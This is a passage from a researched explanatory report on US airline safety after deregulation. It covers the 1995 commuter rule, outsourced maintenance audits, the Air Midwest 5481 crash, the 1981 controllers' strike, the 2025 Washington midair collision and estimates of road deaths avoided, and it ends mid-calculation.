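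The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the head of the FAA, counts 14 accidents on scheduled commuter flights and commuter training flights between December 1991 and January 1994 that killed 56 people. The last two on scheduled flights were at Hibbing, Minnesota, and Columbus, Ohio. In December 1994, an American Eagle plane crashed near Raleigh-Durham, killing 15 of the 20 people on board.

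The deadliest commuter crash of 1994 killed 68 people in October, when an American Eagle ATR 72 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana. AVweb's *NTSB Accident Statistics for 1994* lists it under the stricter Part 121 rules, because the plane had more than 30 seats, and counts 25 deaths on Part 135 commuter airlines that year. Opponents of new rules complained that the press and public were blaming Part 135 for accidents on Part 121 flights.

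The NTSB had begun a study of the industry in February 1994. Its staff interviewed managers, pilots, flight attendants and mechanics at 21 commuter airlines and held a three-day public forum in Atlanta. They found that many airlines routinely scheduled pilots for only eight hours' rest, although the FAA had meant this for unexpected delays. Some pilots had 15 minutes or less between flights to plan the next one, calculate its weight and fuel, and oversee the loading of bags. New captains worried that a late departure would count against them.

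The accident rate for commuter airlines was a quarter of what it had been in 1980 but still twice that of domestic Part 121 airlines. The NTSB accepted that rules did not explain the whole difference. Commuter planes fly lower, so they cannot always climb above bad weather, and they use more airports without advanced landing aids. The NTSB still recommended moving all scheduled flights in planes with 20 or more seats to Part 121. For planes with 10 to 19 seats, it wanted Part 121 or an equivalent "wherever possible".

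### The rule of December 1995

The FAA proposed a single standard in March 1995 and published the final rule on 20 December. The rule moved scheduled passenger flights in planes with 10 to 30 seats to Part 121, along with scheduled flights in jets of any size. Most requirements took effect 15 months later, in March 1997. Savage calculates that more than 98 percent of flying on commuter airlines would then come under Part 121.

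The airlines had to employ dispatchers, write much longer operating manuals and, in some cases, install weather radar. They could no longer hire pilots aged 60 or over, but those already working for them could stay until December 1999. A separate rule brought pilot training up to the Part 121 standard.

Many airlines objected to the cost. One critic put it at $1.6 billion, but the FAA found no evidence for that figure. The agency had first estimated $275 million, then relaxed some requirements and lowered its estimate to $117.8 million over 15 years. The lower cost would add an average of 62 cents to a one-way ticket on planes with 10 to 19 seats and 30 cents on planes with 20 to 30 seats.

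The FAA expected the affected airlines to have 67 more accidents over the same 15 years than they would at the Part 121 accident rate. If the rule prevented all 67, it would cost about $1.8 million per accident prevented. If it prevented only one in ten, it would cost nearly $18 million for each, which could still be reasonable for accidents that killed many people but not for minor ones. The FAA could not determine which requirements would have prevented which past accidents, so its estimate of the benefits depended on how much of the difference in accident rates was due to the difference in rules.

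Opponents also warned that the rule could make flying more dangerous. Airlines could avoid it by replacing 19-seat turboprops with piston-engined planes of nine seats or fewer, which crashed more often. The FAA took this seriously and gave older planes with 10 to 19 seats 15 years to meet Part 121's standards for aircraft performance, such as being able to clear obstacles if an engine fails on take-off. It also dropped a requirement that these planes have emergency floor lighting, because of the cost.

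The International Airline Passengers Association wanted the FAA to include the smallest planes because they were the most dangerous. But the rule left helicopters, single-engine planes, most on-demand flights and scheduled propeller planes with nine or fewer seats under Part 135. Alaskan airlines said higher costs could double some fares in places with no roads. The FAA did not give them a general exemption, but it let a few operators of single-engine, ten-passenger Otters keep the tenth seat.

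The rule did not resolve pilot fatigue, one of the NTSB's main concerns. The FAA let the affected commuter airlines keep their Part 135 limits on flying hours for the time being because it was planning to rewrite the limits for all airlines.

*Commuter Category Airline Safety*, a later NTSB summary, lists commuter airline safety among the issues on which the board's recommendations have made travellers safer. It is hard to tell how much of the later improvement the 1995 rule caused, because after 1997 the official figures no longer separated most commuter flights from those of large airlines, and the planes were still improving. Part 121 also could not guarantee proper maintenance. Air Midwest Flight 5481 crashed in 2003 after faulty work by a maintenance contractor.

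### Flights under contract

Commuter airlines are now usually called regional airlines, and many of them fly jets. *The Cost of Reorganizing Production* (Kim, Park and Yoon, 2026) reports that regional airlines operated 40 percent of US departures in 2019. Some belong to a large airline, and others are independent and may fly for several large airlines at once.

Under a capacity purchase agreement, the most common type of contract described in the paper, the large airline chooses the routes and schedules, sets the fares and sells the seats. It pays the regional airline for each aircraft, departure and hour of operation, and reimburses certain expenses. The regional airline does not have to compete for passengers on price, but it must win and renew contracts, so it may still feel pressure to cut costs, including on training and maintenance. The large airline has a reason to prevent this, since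 its name is on the plane, but it can see less of the regional airline's daily work than of its own.

The worst recent crash of a contracted flight was in February 2009, when a Colgan Air turboprop flying for Continental crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had reacted wrongly to a warning that the plane was about to stall. Colgan operated under Part 121, the same rules as the major airlines, so the accident raised doubts about pilots' experience and training at regional airlines. In 2013 the FAA raised the qualifications for all airline first officers.

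That change affected regional airlines most because they hire many new pilots. According to Kim and colleagues, Republic Airways blamed the new requirements for a shortage of qualified pilots, and in 2014 its subsidiary Chautauqua withdrew planes from its contracts with American and United. Kim and colleagues also simulate a permanent increase in the cost of regional flying and find that fewer airlines serve each route. Their study does not measure safety, but it supports the warning from 1995 that costly safety rules can reduce service.

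Since the Buffalo crash, fatal accidents have been too rare to show whether contracted flights are riskier. The next accident to kill more than one passenger on a U.S. airline's scheduled Part 121 flight came in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington. American Airlines owns PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, so Kim and colleagues would not count the flight as outsourced.

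Small planes and on-demand flights still operate under different rules. AVweb's *NTSB Safety Investigation Targets Part 135 Operators* describes an NTSB review of more than 500 accidents between 2010 and 2022 on commuter airlines, air tours, air ambulances and charter flights. The review left out Part 121 airlines, and a count of accidents alone is not enough to compare them with such varied kinds of flying. The NTSB urged Part 135 operators to make better use of recorded flight data to find and correct unsafe flying before it causes an accident.

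## Maintenance done by outside contractors

Large airlines also pay outside companies to maintain their planes. Critics worry that price competition harms safety through this outsourcing, because the cheapest contractor may also be the least careful, and the airline's own managers see less of the work. But the government has let airlines use outside repair shops since 1938, 40 years before deregulation.

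### Who does the work and who answers for it

Airlines contract out everything from brake and landing gear work to complete engine overhauls. The biggest jobs are heavy airframe checks, in which mechanics spend up to seven weeks taking a plane apart, inspecting it and rebuilding it.

Most of this work goes to repair stations, which are outside companies with an FAA certificate. To get one, a company must show that it has suitable equipment, staff, manufacturers' instructions and an inspection system. *Review of Air Carriers' Use of Aircraft Repair Stations*, a 2003 audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, notes that certificates for American stations lasted indefinitely, while foreign stations had to renew theirs every one or two years.

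An airline stays legally responsible for the condition of its planes no matter who works on them, and contractors must follow the airline's maintenance manual. Since 1996, the airline has also had to audit a repair station before using it for major work. One FAA office inspects the station, and another checks how well the airline supervises it.

### Why airlines sent more work out

The 2003 audit estimated that airlines could save as much as 30 to 40 percent by outsourcing, mainly because repair stations paid lower wages. Airlines that outsourced also avoided buying specialised equipment they would seldom use. Price competition after 1978 made these savings more valuable.

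New airlines had the most to gain from contracting out maintenance, since they had no workshops to close. GAO reported in the 1990s that repair stations did nearly half of all maintenance for US airlines and cargo companies, and that their use had grown particularly among new companies. The older airlines followed, especially when they ran short of money after 2001. Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, told a House subcommittee in 2007 that eight airlines had filed for bankruptcy since 2001 and that outsourcing had been one of the main ways to cut costs.

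The inspector general's office tracked maintenance spending at nine major airlines.

| Year | Share of maintenance spending outsourced | Amount outsourced |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 37% | $1.5 billion |
| 2002 | 47% | $2.5 billion |
| 2005 | 62% | $3.4 billion |
| 2007 | 64% | Not given |

Airlines differed widely in how much of their maintenance they outsourced. In 2002 Alaska Airlines outsourced 79 percent and United 33 percent, according to a news story reposted by BLET, a rail union.

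Outsourcing of heavy checks grew even faster. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Air Carriers' Outsourcing of Aircraft Maintenance* (2008) reports that a slightly different group of nine airlines outsourced 34 percent of these checks in 2003 and 71 percent in 2007. Foreign stations did 246 of the 1,274 checks in 2007, or about 19 percent. These figures overstate the industry-wide shift because the auditors left out American Airlines, the largest carrier, which still did its own heavy checks.

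One of the most abrupt changes came at Northwest Airlines, which hired about 1,400 replacements and sent more work to contractors when its 4,400 mechanics went on strike in August 2005. Scovel said that FAA inspectors then recorded at least 121 problems involving replacement mechanics who lacked the knowledge or ability to do their work or paperwork properly. Their inexperience would have been a problem whether the airline or a contractor employed them.

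### The audits of 2003 and 2005

For the 2003 audit, the inspector general's staff visited 12 American and nine foreign repair stations. They found problems at 18 of the 21, including wrong parts, outdated manuals and badly calibrated tools.

The FAA still concentrated on the airlines' own workshops. In one year, the FAA inspectors assigned to one airline made 400 inspections of its in-house maintenance but only seven of the outside repair stations it used, although 44 percent of its maintenance spending went to contractors. The inspectors who oversaw repair stations had many other duties. One was responsible for 21 repair stations, 21 agricultural flying businesses, 12 operators of flights for hire and several other organisations.

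French, German and Irish authorities inspected 138 repair stations on the FAA's behalf, to avoid duplicating work. The auditors reviewed 16 inspection files and found 14 of them incomplete or incomprehensible. Some were in French, and the FAA's one fluent French speaker was responsible for only three of the ten stations concerned. At one station that a foreign authority had already inspected, FAA staff found 45 deficiencies.

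In December 2005 the inspector general's office reported on companies that had no FAA repair certificate. Airlines may use them if an FAA-certified mechanic approves the work and the airline oversees it. The FAA had believed these companies did only minor or emergency repairs, but according to AviationPros' *Airlines' Repair Work Often Done Under Radar*, some replaced engines and doors. The auditors identified 1,400 such companies doing the same kinds of work as certified stations. The FAA had never inspected 104 of them that were abroad.

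A certified mechanic's signature is a weaker safeguard than a repair station certificate, because certified repair stations must also have a quality control system and undergo regular FAA inspections. The FAA responded with a bulletin telling its inspectors how to check contractors' qualifications and training, according to *FAA Issues HBAW On Oversight Of Contract Maintenance Sources* by ARSA, the repair stations' trade association.

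### The audits of 2008 and 2013

By 2008 the FAA had a system for directing inspectors to the riskiest repair stations, but the agency did not know where airlines sent all their work. It asked each airline to list its ten main providers of major maintenance. Reporting was voluntary, and USA Today's *Jet maintenance still under fire* said in 2007 that only seven of nine airlines had complied.

Airlines ranked the providers by the number of orders rather than repairs, so a company that received four emergency slides in separate shipments ranked above one that received 30 in a single batch. Some FAA offices did not count landing gear repair as major maintenance, so a busy landing gear shop might not appear on the list.

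The 2008 auditors visited 15 repair stations, chosen partly because airlines used them heavily. One foreign engine shop had worked on 39 of the 53 engines repaired for an airline, but the FAA inspectors responsible for that airline didn't visit the shop until five years after approving it. Another station repeated one mistake on 24 nose landing gears over two years. The FAA, the airline and the station's own auditors all missed the mistake until the landing gear caused problems in service.

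At a third repair station, two FAA inspections and two audits by airlines already using the station missed serious faults in heavy maintenance. Another airline then found the faults while deciding whether to hire the company. The station stopped work for more than a month to correct them, and the airline chose another contractor. Airline audits can therefore work well, but they don't always find serious faults.

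The first two audits of repair stations could not show how common such faults were, because the auditors did not choose a random sample. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Continues To Face Challenges in Implementing a Risk-Based Approach* (2013) gives a better idea. Its auditors randomly selected 27 stations, examined a sample of 119 work orders, and found errors in 57 (48 percent).

The errors included inaccurate paperwork as well as poor training and tools overdue for calibration, so the figure does not mean that half the repairs were unsafe. It also cannot show whether contractors did worse work than airlines' own workshops, because the auditors did not examine a matching sample from those workshops. The audit is stronger evidence about the FAA's oversight. One inspector found for three years in a row that a station had no current list of required training, and each time accepted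 its promise to fix the problem.

### Air Midwest Flight 5481

On 8 January 2003 a 19-seat Beech 1900D crashed just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. Air Midwest was flying it as US Airways Express under the stricter Part 121 rules. The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) traces the crash to a maintenance check two nights earlier and to how the plane was loaded.

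Air Midwest had the check done at its maintenance base in Huntington, West Virginia. It had hired Raytheon Aerospace to run the work there, and Raytheon Aerospace had hired Structural Modification and Repair Technicians (SMART) to supply the mechanics. None of the seven maintenance workers on duty that night worked for Air Midwest. The airline's only representative at the base worked the day shift and told investigators that he had "no authority over anybody."

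A SMART mechanic had to check the cables that move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. He had started at Huntington less than two months earlier and had never done this check on a Beech 1900D. He found the cables too loose and tightened them. The manual had no separate procedure for this adjustment, so he should have followed all the steps for setting up the elevator. He and the Raytheon Aerospace inspector who was training him agreed to skip several of them.

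Because of the adjustment, the elevator could move only about 7 degrees nose-down, half the normal amount. One of the skipped steps, calibrating a sensor for the flight data recorder, would probably have exposed the mistake.

The rules required a second person to inspect this work because an error could endanger the plane. The inspector who approved it had trained the mechanic and agreed to the shortcuts. The NTSB concluded that this made the inspection less independent, but the rules did not explicitly forbid him from inspecting the work.

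The plane then made nine flights without trouble. On the tenth, it was overweight and tail-heavy, so the pilots needed more nose-down control than usual.

| | Crew's calculation | NTSB's estimate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 17,028 lb | 17,700 lb | 17,120 lb |
| Centre of gravity (a higher figure is further back) | 37.8% | 45.5% | 40% |

The crew had followed the airline's approved method, which used average weights for passengers and bags, but the FAA's guidance on those averages was wrong. According to the NTSB's simulations, the pilots needed about 9.5 degrees of nose-down elevator to regain control. A correctly adjusted elevator would have provided that even with the excess weight. With the faulty adjustment, the plane might still have been controllable if its load had been within limits.

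The Center for Public Integrity links the crash to the use of uncertified contractors, which the 2005 audit criticised. The details support criticism of long chains of contractors. The site manager estimated that SMART's mechanics stayed about three months on average, which gave few of them time to gain much experience of the plane. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline visited Huntington in September 2002, but said he did not know before the crash that outside contractors were working there.

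The NTSB still accepted that airlines could use contractors successfully if they supervised them, as it had in its report on ValuJet, whose contractor had mishandled oxygen generators. It recommended that airline staff be present for much of the work and inspection on critical systems. It also wanted the FAA to stop inspectors from approving jobs on which they had trained the mechanic. An airline's own mechanics could have made the same mistakes, but the contracts at Huntington had left the airline with almost nobody in a position to notice them.

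### Does outsourcing cause accidents?

Airlines and repair stations point out that a company that overhauls engines every day may do it better than an airline that does it only occasionally. They also note that flying became safer as outsourcing grew. In his 2007 testimony, Scovel himself called the industry's record over the previous five years remarkable. In-house maintenance can also go wrong, as it did at Eastern Air Lines and before the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261.

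The falling accident rate is weak evidence that outsourcing is harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that faulty maintenance contributes to one accident in ten, and that outsourced work is 50 percent more likely than in-house work to cause one. Raising the outsourced share from 37 to 64 percent would then increase maintenance-related accidents by about 11 percent, but all accidents by only about 1 percent. Better aircraft and training would easily offset that increase.

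Oster and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Marais and Robichaud, who found that improper or inadequate maintenance had a small but significant effect on accident risk. Accidents in which it played a part were also more serious than average. This research concerns maintenance in general, so it does not show whether contractors' work is better or worse.

A direct test would compare accidents or incidents at airlines that outsource different shares of their maintenance. That comparison could mislead, because airlines in financial trouble have often outsourced more to save money and may be less safe for other reasons. New airlines also rely heavily on contractors and have less experience. A convincing study would have to follow the same airlines as they changed contractors or moved particular maintenance tasks, while allowing for their finances, fleets and routes. The causal evidence is thin,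 and accident figures do not prove either side's case.

### Work done abroad

Mechanics' unions object most strongly to foreign repair stations. They argue that weaker background checks, drug testing and FAA inspection give these stations an unfair advantage and could affect safety.

The complaint about inspection has some support. In January 2007 the FAA had 103 inspectors for 692 foreign stations, but spread them unevenly. Its London office had 45 inspectors for 163 stations, while its Singapore office had four for 103. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Reposting of Redacted Audit* (2009) also says a 2003 review found security vulnerabilities at repair stations both on and off airport property.

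The 2003 auditors, however, found repair problems of a similar type and extent at American and foreign stations. They visited only nine foreign stations, so they could have missed a modest difference, but their findings don't support the idea that foreign work was generally much worse.

Congress has since acted to narrow the differences in the rules. Repair station employees in the United States who maintain airline planes must take part in drug and alcohol testing, but for decades those abroad did not have to. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to propose a testing rule for foreign stations, and the agency issued the final version in December 2024. It covers employees who do safety-sensitive maintenance on Part 121 airlines' planes and gives stations until December 2027 to comply.

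The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 also addressed two weaknesses that the auditors had identified. It called for annual, unannounced FAA inspections of foreign stations, as far as international agreements allow, and required airlines to report heavy maintenance done on their aircraft abroad. Unannounced inspections are harder for stations to prepare for, and the reports should help the FAA decide where to send its inspectors.

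## Hub airports, the 1981 controllers' strike and crowded airspace

Airlines choose their own mechanics but share runways and air traffic controllers. Critics of the 1978 Act feared that it would send more planes to the same airports at the same times and make collisions more likely, however careful each airline was. This is hard to test because the government fired most of its controllers in August 1981, less than three years after the Act.

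### Why airlines built hubs

Once airlines could choose their own routes, they arranged them like the spokes of a wheel, with a hub airport at the centre. An airline that flies from its hub to 20 other cities connects 210 pairs of cities, 20 of them nonstop and 190 with one change. Connecting every pair directly would take 210 routes, many with too few passengers to fill a plane. The Heritage Foundation says hubs let airlines use their equipment and staff more efficiently.

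Passengers can change planes quickly only if the planes are at the hub at the same time, so airlines schedule a wave of arrivals followed by a wave of departures. If 20 planes arrive over three hours, one lands every nine minutes, compared with one every 90 seconds if they all arrive within half an hour. The runways may then be quiet until the next wave.

Savage reports that departures on scheduled airlines rose by 44 percent from 1978 to 1987, while capacity did not grow. No major new airport opened between Dallas-Fort Worth in 1973 and Denver in 1995. But deregulation caused only part of the growth in departures. Savage and Bylow estimated that it increased them by 6.7 percent, which implies a rise of about 35 percent without the Act. The waves of flights at hubs are easier to attribute to deregulation, because they depended on airlines being free to choose their routes.

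Landing fees did little to spread traffic across the day. Airports charged by weight, not time of day, so a small plane paid little to land at the busiest hour, even though it could delay the planes behind it. An airline that dominates a hub has some reason to avoid overcrowding because its own passengers suffer most of the delay, while airlines that share an airport each bear only part of the delay they cause. By 1987, according to the Transportation Research Board, a single airline controlled more than two thirds of the traffic at each of 14 major hubs.

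Controllers can keep crowding from making flying more dangerous by making planes wait. Delays were a major public complaint by 1987, and Savage notes that some airlines published unrealistically short flight times. Crowding becomes dangerous when controllers have more planes than they can follow, or accept smaller gaps between planes to keep traffic moving. Safety at busy airports therefore depended heavily on having enough experienced controllers.

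### The strike

The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, the controllers' union, went on strike on 3 August 1981. It wanted a $10,000 pay rise, a shorter working week and easier retirement. Many members saw the pay demand as a bargaining position and cared more about hours and retirement.

Federal employees had no legal right to strike. President Reagan argued that government "cannot close down the assembly line", according to the ABA Journal article *August 5, 1981*. On 5 August he fired the 11,345 controllers who had ignored his order to return to work. The union lost its right to represent controllers that October.

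The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation from August and September 1981, reports that about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers had walked out. Investigators surveyed 45 facilities and interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors. The reduced system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. *The 1981 US Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, an entry in the volunteer-written encyclopedia h2g2, reports that about 3,000 supervisors and 900 military controllers joined those still working, and that staff were prepared to work 60-hour weeks.

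The FAA also limited flights. *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, an article in the left-wing magazine *Dollars & Sense*, put the cuts at 25 percent overall and 50 percent at major airports during rush hours. It warned that the cuts might destroy the new low-fare airlines, which relied on busy airports at busy times. The FAA based each airline's allowance on its flights before the strike, so at least five more low-fare airlines that had announced plans to start flying would get none. The warning proved too gloomy, since dozens of new airlines had entered the market by 1984.

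The FAA expected to rebuild the workforce in two years, but it took much longer. Savage reports that there were still fewer controllers in 1987 than before the strike. Jetwhine (2026), an aviation blog, quotes an FAA official who told Congress in 2008 that the workforce was fully staffed again by 1992. Nearly 28,000 people had entered the agency's screening programme by then.

### Separating the strike from deregulation

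The strike was a dispute between the government and its employees. Deregulation did not cause the dismissals, but the effects of the dismissals and deregulation overlapped. At first, the limits on flights held back some of the growth that deregulation would have allowed. By the mid-1980s airlines were operating many more flights than in 1978, and the FAA still had fewer controllers than before the strike. In 1987 GAO told Congress that the strike, slow economic growth and higher fuel prices had obscured the full effect of deregulation.

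Accidents did not increase, so crowding and the loss of controllers together did no visible harm. If accidents had increased, researchers would have struggled to tell which of the two was to blame. The conclusion is less certain for the period just after the strike, because the limits on flights may have offset the danger from having fewer controllers.

Oster and Zorn sorted accidents by cause and found that air traffic control set off just under 5 percent of those at the established airlines, both before and after deregulation. Rose reasons that if congestion and the loss of controllers had degraded the system, accidents caused by controllers or by other aircraft should have become more common. Instead, both kinds fell at least as fast as accidents in general. By then, air traffic control caused only about one accident per nine million departures, so the decline is stronger evidence against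 a large increase in risk than against a modest one.

Hubs might also add risk by making passengers take off and land more often. Rose cites figures showing that 27.3 percent of trips involved a change of plane in 1978 and 32.8 percent in 1990. If all other passengers flew nonstop, the average trip went from 1.273 flights to 1.328, an increase of 4.3 percent. The accident rate per flight fell by 54 percent between the decade before deregulation and the decade after, so even with the extra flights, the risk per trip fell by 52 percent. Rose had no figures on stops where passengers stayed on the plane, but she doubts they would change the conclusion.

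### Counting near-collisions

Critics of deregulation preferred to cite near-collisions as a warning sign. McKenzie and Shughart found that reports of near-collisions rose 3.6-fold, from 231 in 1972 to 840 in 1986, while passenger miles grew about 2.5-fold.

Near-collisions can grow faster than traffic even if pilots and controllers are as careful as ever. Each plane can come too close to any other plane nearby, so the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of planes. With 44 percent more planes in the same airspace at the same time, controllers would have about twice as many pairs to keep apart (1.44² ≈ 2.07). This calculation overstates the increase where planes fly at different times or on separate routes, but it shows why waves of traffic strain controllers.

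Near-collision reports are a poor measure of how often planes came close to each other. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA did not punish airlines that reported their own near-collisions, and it received an average of 1,620 reports a year. The protection ended in 1972, and the number of reports fell to 231. Near-collisions themselves are very unlikely to have fallen by 86 percent in a year.

Comparing reports of near-collisions in 1982 with those in 1986 exaggerates how much more dangerous the skies became. Reports dropped sharply in 1981 and 1982, possibly because the FAA had fewer controllers available to handle them, though the limits on flights probably reduced actual near-collisions too. In 1985 the FAA introduced a new monitoring system, which may explain the apparent rise in 1985 and 1986.

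McKenzie and Shughart found no statistically significant direct link between deregulation and the number of near-collision reports. But reports rose closely with passenger miles, so deregulation may have added some near-collisions by increasing air travel.

Local figures could be more useful than national ones, because changes in national reporting rules are less likely to distort a study of one area over a short period. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* describes a study around Los Angeles that found fewer near-collisions after the FAA changed the rules for the airspace, including fewer between airliners and private planes that were not under air traffic control.

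The government also required better equipment. By the mid-1990s, private planes in certain busy areas had to carry Mode C transponders, which automatically report a plane's altitude to controllers. Large airlines had installed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the subject of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1989 report for Congress, *Safer Skies with TCAS*. TCAS picks up transponder signals from nearby aircraft and warns the pilots. If a collision seems likely, it can tell them to climb or descend, which gives them some protection even when a controller makes a mistake.

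### The Washington collision of 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB called it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

According to the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the jet was approaching Runway 1 when the controller asked its pilots to land on Runway 33 instead. That took it across a helicopter route along the Potomac River. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The helicopter's instructor said he could see it and asked to stay clear of it by eye, and the controller approved. But five airplanes were approaching in the dark, and because of poor radio reception the crew had not heard that this one was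 "circling" to the other runway.

About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it. Someone on board pressed a microphone switch at that moment, which blocked the key words. The controller never warned the jet's pilots about the helicopter.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* places much of the blame on the FAA. The agency had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly, and relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. After a near-collision in the same place in 2013, a group of tower staff proposed removing or moving the route, but the FAA chose not to act.

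The NTSB listed airline scheduling as a contributing factor in the collision, along with an unsustainable arrival rate and growing traffic. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) explains the role of scheduling. The government allowed airlines 67 take-off and landing slots an hour at Reagan National. Some airlines grouped their slots in the first and last half hours of a two-hour block, so a busy end to one block could be followed immediately by a busy start to the next. Traffic at times reached 80 or more take-offs and landings an hour. Controllers often coped by sending arriving planes to Runway 33, as they did on the night of the collision.

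This is the best recent evidence that airlines' schedules can affect safety, but deregulation is only partly relevant. Airlines already had considerable freedom to set their timetables under the CAB. Congress itself had added seven hourly slots to the 60 in the FAA's rules, for a total of 67. The NTSB recommended assigning slots in half-hour periods, as the FAA does at New York's LaGuardia. That would reduce the bunching without restoring government control of fares or routes.

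The collision also fits the argument about overworked controllers, although a staff shortage that night did not cause it. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft on his frequency. With a separate helicopter controller, he would have had seven. Homendy says the tower was below its staffing target but had enough people on duty to separate the jobs. The supervisor had chosen to keep them combined, and the NTSB thought that complacency and a long stint without a break had probably made him less alert.

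Pay may have weakened the tower's staffing over a longer period. In 2018 the FAA moved the tower to a lower grade after changing how it counted traffic, a decision about a public workforce that airlines did not make. Soper reports that experienced controllers then left and others became harder to recruit, in an expensive city where the pay gap between grades could reach 15 percent.

The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but it does not issue instructions to climb or descend at such low altitudes. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says a newer system that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB had recommended this technology before, but the FAA had not required it.

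### Paying for air traffic control

The growing tax revenue in the government's aviation trust fund did not quickly produce a better system. The FAA's grand modernisation plan of 1981 was years late and well over budget when it was cancelled in 1994. Ageing computers failed at control facilities in 1995 and 1996. According to Savage, many people blamed government purchasing rules and Congress's interference in how the FAA spent the trust fund.

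Some supporters of deregulation wanted to extend it to airports and air traffic control. McKenzie argued in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute that the good safety record of deregulated airlines supported doing so. Either deregulating air traffic control or moving it to the fee-funded authority that the Aviation Safety Commission had proposed could free it from yearly budget disputes in Congress. But airlines would still bunch their flights unless the fees were higher at busy times.

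In November 2025, during a federal government shutdown caused by a budget dispute, the Department of Transportation announced a 10 percent cut in flights at 40 busy airports to maintain safety (*U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Outline*, 2025). OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, described growing strain on air traffic control and said the FAA would have to rebuild staffing afterwards. As in 1981, the government reduced traffic because of a shortage of controllers, not because of airline scheduling.

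The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026, which kept planes from taking off, had a different cause. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that communications became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and that traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001.

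FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the ground stop was caused by the bad installation of a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through despite continuing trouble, and a flood of messages spread across the FAA's network. The contractor, L3Harris, instead emphasised that two types of router were incompatible, though both explanations could be true.

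Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and that nobody had monitored the network adequately. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that he also admitted the FAA had not supervised the contractor well enough. His department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which said it would cooperate.

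Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA to $50 billion after the outage, on top of the $12.5 billion Congress had provided the year before. With more money, the FAA could replace old equipment sooner, but this failure happened during an upgrade. The FAA would also need enough skilled people to supervise the work, and Duffy said they were hard to find.

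## Lives lost in the air and lives saved on the road

Driving is far more dangerous than flying, so moving people from cars to planes is likely to save lives. Savage gives death rates for the late 1980s of 12.8 per billion passenger miles by car and 0.27 by airline. At those rates, moving a billion passenger miles from road to air would prevent 12 or 13 deaths. If deregulation made flying cheaper and more frequent, it could have saved lives overall even if it also made flying somewhat riskier.

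Some travellers switch from driving to flying for the same journey, for example by taking a commuter flight to a hub airport they used to drive to. Others replace a holiday by car with a flight somewhere else. Nobody recorded how many people made either change because of the 1978 Act, so economists have had to estimate the effect. Their estimates range from 27 to about 1,700 road deaths avoided a year.

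### An estimate that was too large

McKenzie and Warner (1987) give the highest figure in *The Impact of Airline Deregulation on Highway Safety*. They used yearly data from 1966 to 1985 to relate the miles Americans drove to population, income, highway speeds, the cost of driving and whether airlines were deregulated. They estimated that deregulation reduced driving by nearly 4 percent, or 43 billion car miles a year, from 1979 to 1985, which would have prevented just under 1,700 deaths a year. But they had no direct measure of air fares, so their estimate could include the effects of anything else that reduced driving after 1978.

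Rose checked whether airlines had gained enough traffic for this to be true. With two people in each car, 43 billion car miles is 86 billion passenger miles. Airline traffic grew by only about 140 billion passenger miles from 1975 to 1985, so former drivers would have to account for about 60 percent of the decade's growth, which Rose found implausible.

The estimate also conflicts with another by the same two economists. McKenzie reports that he and Warner thought deregulation had increased air travel by an average of 11.4 percent. *Fear of Flying? Not According to the Facts*, a Heritage Foundation paper, equates a 16 percent increase with 58 billion passenger miles in 1986, so 11.4 percent would be about 41 billion. The estimate of reduced driving implies that cars lost twice that many passenger miles to planes, which can hardly be right.

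Rose did not dismiss the argument, however. She calculated that if the true effect were only a fifth as large, it would still save more than 300 lives a year. That was more than the number of passengers who had died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

### From cheaper fares to fewer road deaths

*The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities* (Bylow and Savage, 1991) makes a more careful estimate in four steps, using yearly figures from 1965 to 1988.

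They first estimated how air travel affects driving between cities. They counted only miles on interstates and main rural roads, because flights do not compete with trips across town. This driving fell by about 1.8 percent when flying became 10 percent cheaper relative to car fuel, and by about 0.9 percent when airlines flew 10 percent more flights.

They then estimated that deregulation had lowered fares by 8.6 percent and increased departures by 6.7 percent, after allowing for wages, fuel prices, aircraft size, trip length and the long-term trend.

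The third step combines these results:

change in ln(car miles) = 0.176 × ln(0.914) − 0.092 × ln(1.067) ≈ −0.022

- **0.914** is the ratio of fares with deregulation to fares without it.
- **1.067** is the same ratio for the number of flights.
- **0.176** and **0.092** measure how strongly driving responds to each.

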